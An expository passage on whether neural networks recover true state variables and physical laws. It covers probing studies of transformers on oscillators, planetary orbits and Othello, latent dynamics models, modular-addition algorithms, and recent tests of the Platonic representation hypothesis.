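Two networks that represent a system differently may use different coordinates for the same state, or they may compute different functions that agree only on the training data. Experiments on simple systems can help tell these cases apart, because researchers know the true state and the true law.

### An oscillator

A mass on a frictionless spring has a position x and a velocity v that obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x, where ω sets how fast it oscillates. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, generated 5,000 series of 65 steps, each with its own ω and time step Δt. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. (A transformer is a network that can draw on all the earlier items in a sequence. Most language models are transformers.)

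The inputs already contain the state, so the experiment is about the law, which a transformer must infer from the earlier steps of each series. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods:

- A linear multistep method extrapolates from the rates of change at several recent steps.
- A Taylor expansion adds corrections proportional to Δt, Δt², Δt³ and so on.
- The matrix exponential multiplies the current state by the exact matrix for one step.

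The exact matrix gives

x′ = x cos ωΔt + (v/ω) sin ωΔt, v′ = v cos ωΔt − ωx sin ωΔt.

These methods compute different functions, not the same function in different coordinates. Starting from x = 1 and v = 0, a Taylor expansion up to Δt³ predicts the next position almost perfectly when ωΔt = 0.1. When the step is a quarter of a period, it predicts −0.23, but the true position is 0. The training data included steps as long as a full period, so accurate predictions are already evidence against the two approximate methods.

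Each method also has an intermediate, a matrix that a transformer using the method would have to compute between input and output. Kantamneni and colleagues tested each intermediate against four criteria:

1. A linear function of the hidden states can predict the intermediate.
2. Transformers that encode it better also make better predictions.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variance of some hidden state.
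4. Replacing that hidden state with one computed from the intermediate preserves the predictions, and altering the intermediate changes them in the expected way.

The table gives one score for each criterion. The fourth score is the fraction of transformers that still did better than guessing after the replacement.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
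| 1. Encoding | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Successful replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential scores highest on all four criteria. The other two methods' scores are not low, but all three intermediates depend on the same ω and Δt, so a test for one partly detects the others. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed this by constructing artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. On the first and third criteria, the other two methods scored about as well on these states as they had in the real transformers.

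The evidence is much weaker for a spring with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance of a hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore warn against generalising from the frictionless case. They do not rule out that the transformers combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

Even a transformer that uses the matrix exponential could store it in several ways, such as cos ωΔt or the angle ωΔt. The oscillator tests looked only for linear encodings. In a simpler task, where transformers had to infer w from examples of y = wx, the researchers also looked for w². Some transformers encoded w as w², and setting the stored value to match w = 0.5 produced outputs for both w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, because squaring removes the sign. A transformer could also avoid using w by scaling an earlier answer, as in y₂ = (x₂/x₁)y₁.

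### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² > 0.9999).

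To find out whether the transformer had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed the inductive bias probe. It tests how a trained model generalises from a small amount of data on a new task:

1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the true state.
2. Train the model further on a few examples of the task.
3. Record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many such tasks, and check whether inputs with similar states tend to receive similar answers.

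For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks, each a linear function of these quantities. The transformer's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

The transformer's coordinates could partly explain this poor result. If it stored the size, shape and orientation of each orbit, for example, a linear function of position and velocity would be nonlinear in those coordinates and harder to learn from a few examples. For systems with finitely many states, the probe avoids this problem by giving each state a random answer and checking only which inputs share a state.

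Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to predict gravitational force, but its predictions for our solar system were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe its predictions on five other samples. Each sample gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When a model received the true state instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

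A change of coordinates alone would not explain this, because a force law stays the same law in any coordinates, even if its formula becomes awkward. The experiment shows that the further-trained transformer computes the wrong function for a quantity its original training never scored. The five formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions, since symbolic regression can return very different formulas when it fits inaccurate data. The task was also harder than it looks because the transformer received only positions, and the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit.

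The probe gave similar results for the board game Othello, where models saw only the sequence of moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to move sequences that lead to the same board, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. For distinguishing different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, the boards it got wrong often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards.

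The trained models may still have had information about the board. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, so a model must tell them apart to predict whole games perfectly. Linear probes had already recovered the board from another Othello network, but the inductive bias probe measures whether further training uses such information.

### Kepler's coordinates and Newton's

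Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of 768 numbers. These lists started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, and the transformer had to learn during training which bins were close together.

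The trained lists encoded position only roughly, and a linear probe recovered it with an R² of about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues used the recovered positions to draw a circular orbit, it appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Gravity depends on distance, which is difficult to calculate from such imprecise positions.

They studied the problem further with simple oscillations. With V bins and D training positions, the probe's error followed

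1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality of map.

The bins are unnecessary if the transformer receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than using bins. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate when a model uses its own predictions as inputs, and that bins limit this by rounding. When they added noise to the inputs during training, the model without bins became robust to such errors and predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every amount of data they tested.

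This still did not produce Newtonian forces. The transformer's representation depended on how many earlier positions it could use. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for the force and for the parameters of the elliptical orbit.

| Earlier positions available | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the version with 2 positions Newtonian and the version with 100 Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces.

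Both are adequate descriptions of the same orbits. In units where the sun's gravitational parameter is 1, a planet at distance r with speed v has an orbit of semi-major axis a (half the ellipse's length), where

v²/2 − 1/r = −1/(2a).

In an orbit whose distance from the sun varies between 0.5 and 1.5, the speed at the nearest point is 1.73, and the equation gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so a = 1. At the farthest point the speed is 0.58, and the equation again gives a = 1. The force per unit mass, 1/r², falls from 4 to 0.44 between these points. The position and velocity also determine the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the nearest point of the orbit. Its length is the orbit's eccentricity e, which is 0.5 throughout this orbit.

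The state in the plane consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The semi-major axis a and the two components of this vector are constant. A fourth number, the mean anomaly M, measures how far the planet is through its orbit and grows by Δt/a^(3/2) at each step. As long as the orbits are not circular and all run in the same direction, converting from position and velocity to these four numbers is a change of coordinates.

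The difficulty moves from the law to the decoder. In Kepler's coordinates, the law only adds to M, but finding the planet's position requires solving

M = E − e sin E

for an angle E, which has no elementary formula. In Newton's coordinates, the position is part of the state, but the law must apply a force that changes throughout the orbit. The receding dot presented the same choice between a simple law and a simple decoder.

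The two transformers have different inputs and different errors, so they are not simply one model in two coordinate systems. The one with 100 positions predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which a fit to many positions averages out. They found that training worked best with noise of size 0.1 in each coordinate. With positions 0.2 time units apart, this noise changes a velocity estimated from two positions by about 0.7 in each direction, compared with a speed of 1 for a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1.

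The transformers could also behave differently outside the training data. If something knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the force calculation would need only two positions from after the knock, but a fit to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model based on forces would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

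The probes also leave some doubt about which quantity each transformer uses. Because the state determines both the force and the ellipse, even the one it encodes less strongly has an R² of about 0.9. Unlike Kantamneni and colleagues in their work on the oscillator, Liu and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to see whether the predictions changed.

### A pendulum on video

The clearest example of freedom in the choice of coordinates is *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, the study whose learned state resembled a polar plot of a pendulum's motion. Its model encodes two short windows of video, one starting a frame later than the other. The objective rewards mutual information between the two codes, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Applying the same invertible map to both codes does not change their mutual information, so most changes of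 coordinates do not affect the objective. A weak penalty pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian, but the researchers note that this fixes only their scale and centre.

One experiment used 1,200 one-second videos of a real pendulum. The mutual information stopped increasing once the code had two numbers and each window had two frames, which matches the physics of the pendulum. Small nonlinear probes recovered both the angle and the angular velocity from the code. Recovering the angle accurately took four to eight training videos, while the angular velocity took about 256.

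The researchers repeated each training run with ten random seeds and reported the run with the most mutual information. This removes failed runs, but it cannot select the natural coordinates, because every perfect coordinate system has the same mutual information. They point out that a different seed could give very different-looking coordinates for the same dynamics. Giving the code eight numbers made the results vary less between runs, although the codes still occupied only about two dimensions.

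The learned law had equilibria in the right places for the hanging and upright pendulum, as any correct law in smooth coordinates must. The researchers do not claim that it had the right periods, but those could also be tested in any smooth coordinates. Small swings of this pendulum take about 1.16 seconds, or 70 frames, so the eigenvalues of the law at the hanging position should correspond to a turn of about 5.2 degrees per frame.

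### Neural activity and invented dynamics

Neuroscientists use similar models to study recordings of many neurons. A latent state follows a learned law, and a decoder converts it into firing rates. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* that a decoder can give the same firing rates for several latent states if it is not one-to-one. Parts of the state can then change without affecting the output. Training does not penalise these changes, and it favours them if they help the law fit the data. For instance, an extra latent variable that counted time steps could help a model reproduce an average recording even if the real system contained no such counter.

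Versteeg and colleagues simulated 12 neurons driven by a three-variable system of equations and compared models with three kinds of decoder: a linear map, an ordinary neural network and, in a model they call ODIN, a network designed to be approximately one-to-one. To detect learned features that the true system lacks, they measured how much of the learned state's variance a linear function of the true state could explain. With three latent dimensions, the averages were 70% for the linear decoder, 89% for the ordinary network and 93% for ODIN. When the models had more dimensions than the true system, the figure fell quickly for the ordinary network but stayed high for ODIN.

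The linear decoder's figure was also low because the simulated neurons responded nonlinearly, so the decoder could match them only if the latent state was distorted to compensate. In another test, Versteeg and colleagues made the neurons depend linearly on the state. Models with linear decoders still reconstructed the activity best when they had more than three dimensions, but in models with ten, only about four dimensions affected the output.

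The extra dimensions, like the flashes of light that one encoder might store and another discard, are more than a change of coordinates. A one-to-one decoder excludes them but does not determine the coordinates, because if the state is recoded and the decoder undoes the recoding, the decoder is still one-to-one. Versteeg and colleagues describe the search for a unique latent system as futile and aim instead for simple descriptions with few dimensions.

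On recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, ODIN with ten latent dimensions predicted the activity of neurons left out of the input better than a model with a linear decoder and 25 dimensions. Since nobody knows the true latent state of the cortex, this shows that ODIN can predict accurately with few dimensions, but not that the state it inferred is correct.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition has no law of motion, but it is simple enough to show exactly how two perfect solutions can differ. Kantamneni and colleagues mention two earlier papers on transformers that learn it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the transformers use a discrete Fourier transform. *The clock and the pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than one algorithm could be responsible.

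For addition modulo 113, a Fourier representation places each number a on a circle at the angle

θₐ = 2πfa/113,

where the frequency f is a whole number from 1 to 56. With f = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order, so the neighbours of 10 are 9 and 11. With f = 3, they are 48 and 85, because 3 × 38 = 114, which is 1 more than 113.

If the network starts with independent random weights for each number and trains on a random sample of examples, no frequency is more likely than another. This is because multiplying every label by k, for any k from 1 to 112, preserves addition modulo 113. The relabelling turns one set of initial weights and examples into another that is equally likely, and it turns a circle of frequency f into one of frequency kf. Separate runs that each use only a few frequencies will therefore usually use different ones.

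The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points using identities such as

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b,

and the result is the point for a + b on the same circle. The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at the angle (θₐ + θ_b)/2. Doubling this angle gives the sum, and it does not matter which end of the line we measure from, because a difference of half a turn becomes a full turn.

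The midpoint method is less reliable when the two points are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|. For the numbers 10 and 66, this distance is 0.014 at frequency f = 1 but 0.9996 at f = 2. A network that uses several frequencies can therefore add every pair reliably.

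The clock and pizza algorithms can start from the same circles and give the same answers, so comparing how they represent the input numbers would not distinguish them. However, the clock algorithm's signal for the answer is equally strong for every pair of inputs, while the pizza algorithm's signal at each frequency weakens as the two input points approach opposite sides of the circle.

Networks with different frequencies can give the same answer to every problem but assign different probabilities to the wrong answers. For a sum of 76, a clock with f = 1 gives its next highest scores to 75 and 77, while one with f = 3 gives them to 38 and 1. The theorem about equal probabilities therefore does not apply to these networks, and no linear map relates their circles.

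### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Large networks trained on ordinary images and text often seem to become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different architectures, objectives and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, the shadows are images and text.

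Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, it takes the k inputs with the most similar representations in each network and calculates the fraction that the two networks share. The score is the average over all inputs.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed better on a standard set of tasks had more similar sets of nearest neighbours for the same images. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The similarities between items in language models matched those in vision models more closely when the language models were better at predicting text, although the language models had been trained only on text. Huh and colleagues also cite experiments that connected the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another with a trained affine map. The combined network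 often worked well, which is evidence of a stronger kind of similarity than shared neighbours.

One proposed reason that representations converge is that fewer of them are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Extra tasks force an encoder to keep more information, but they don't necessarily restrict its coordinates. If every task has a flexible decoder, each decoder can undo the same recoding, however many tasks there are. With linear decoders, the tasks together can rule out nonlinear recodings.

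The other reason is that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. This would lead to convergence if there were only one best solution. If many coordinate systems are equally good, a larger network can represent more of them, so something else must explain why training arrives at similar ones.

### What neighbour overlap misses

Neighbour overlap is insensitive to some large changes of coordinates. For example, if the halving dot appears at distances of 4.00, 4.10 and 4.25 centimetres, the nearest neighbour of 4.10 is 4.00 whether the network stores the distance z, its logarithm or its cube. Each of these smooth functions is almost a straight line over a short range, so it stretches nearby gaps almost equally. With enough frames from a range that excludes the wall, the overlap between any two of these representations can be arbitrarily close to 1. The measure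 would then show complete convergence even though the networks store different functions of the distance.

When samples are widely spaced, a sample's nearest neighbour can depend on which coordinate the network stores. Among samples at 1, 3 and 4 centimetres, the nearest neighbour of 3 is 4 if the network stores z, but 1 if it stores z³, because 27 is closer to 1 than to 64.

In two dimensions, the overlap can also be low for representations that differ only by a linear map. Stretching one coordinate by a factor of 3 turns a circle of neighbours into an ellipse, and if the samples are dense and evenly spread, only two-thirds of the neighbours remain the same. The addition networks are an extreme example, since neither of the numbers next to 10 on the f = 1 circle is next to it on the f = 3 circle.

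### Tests of the hypothesis

Several studies in 2026 re-examined the evidence with other measures and larger samples. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

Even with this measure, the link depends on the sample size. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image–caption pairs and 10 neighbours, so a pair's neighbours were the closest 1% of the sample. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) increased the sample to as many as a million pairs, and the relationship between language performance and agreement with vision models weakened. In a sample of a million, ten neighbours are the closest 0.001%, a much finer comparison. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the fall in neighbour overlap to this change of scale.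 When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the sample, the overlap stayed close to stable for several kinds of model.

Some similarity also arises by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by recalculating the similarity after shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's. After this correction, little evidence remained that networks converge in their overall geometry. The earlier evidence largely reflected the networks' width and depth, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another.

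Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. The correction adjusted the highest similarity between any two layers, and the chance level of that maximum can change with the model. For one family of language models, the correction reversed the trend with size, from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

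*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) separates relationships between inputs from numerical distances. One of its measures uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Networks increasingly agreed on these relationships, both locally and across the whole dataset, but agreed less when the comparison required similar distances. Shi and colleagues point out that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so the tree provides less independent evidence of global agreement than it might seem.

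These tests mainly concern images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) observes that researchers have barely studied convergence in models that predict how actions change a state.

### How networks can converge without being identifiable

Non-identifiability concerns every solution with the lowest loss, while the evidence for convergence concerns the solutions that training reaches. Both can hold if training tends to reach similar solutions. Braun and colleagues' network with an elephant in its hidden layer shows that a very different solution exists, but they constructed it deliberately. Shared data, similar architectures and similar optimisers could all keep ordinary training runs away from such solutions.

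Agreement between networks also does not show that they have found the true variables, since they could all store the logarithm of the halving dot's distance instead. Huh and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that different senses may carry different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

Networks can learn representations that share some properties and differ in others. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of contrastive learning in which two learners train on the same data with different objectives. With enough data, both learn the same underlying relation between inputs, but each applies its own increasing function to it. They therefore rank pairs of inputs by closeness in the same order but assign them different distances. Shi and colleagues also study a network with a linear encoder and decoder, where the loss allows any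 invertible linear recoding and the training procedure determines whether distances match between runs. Experiments on these two models confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.
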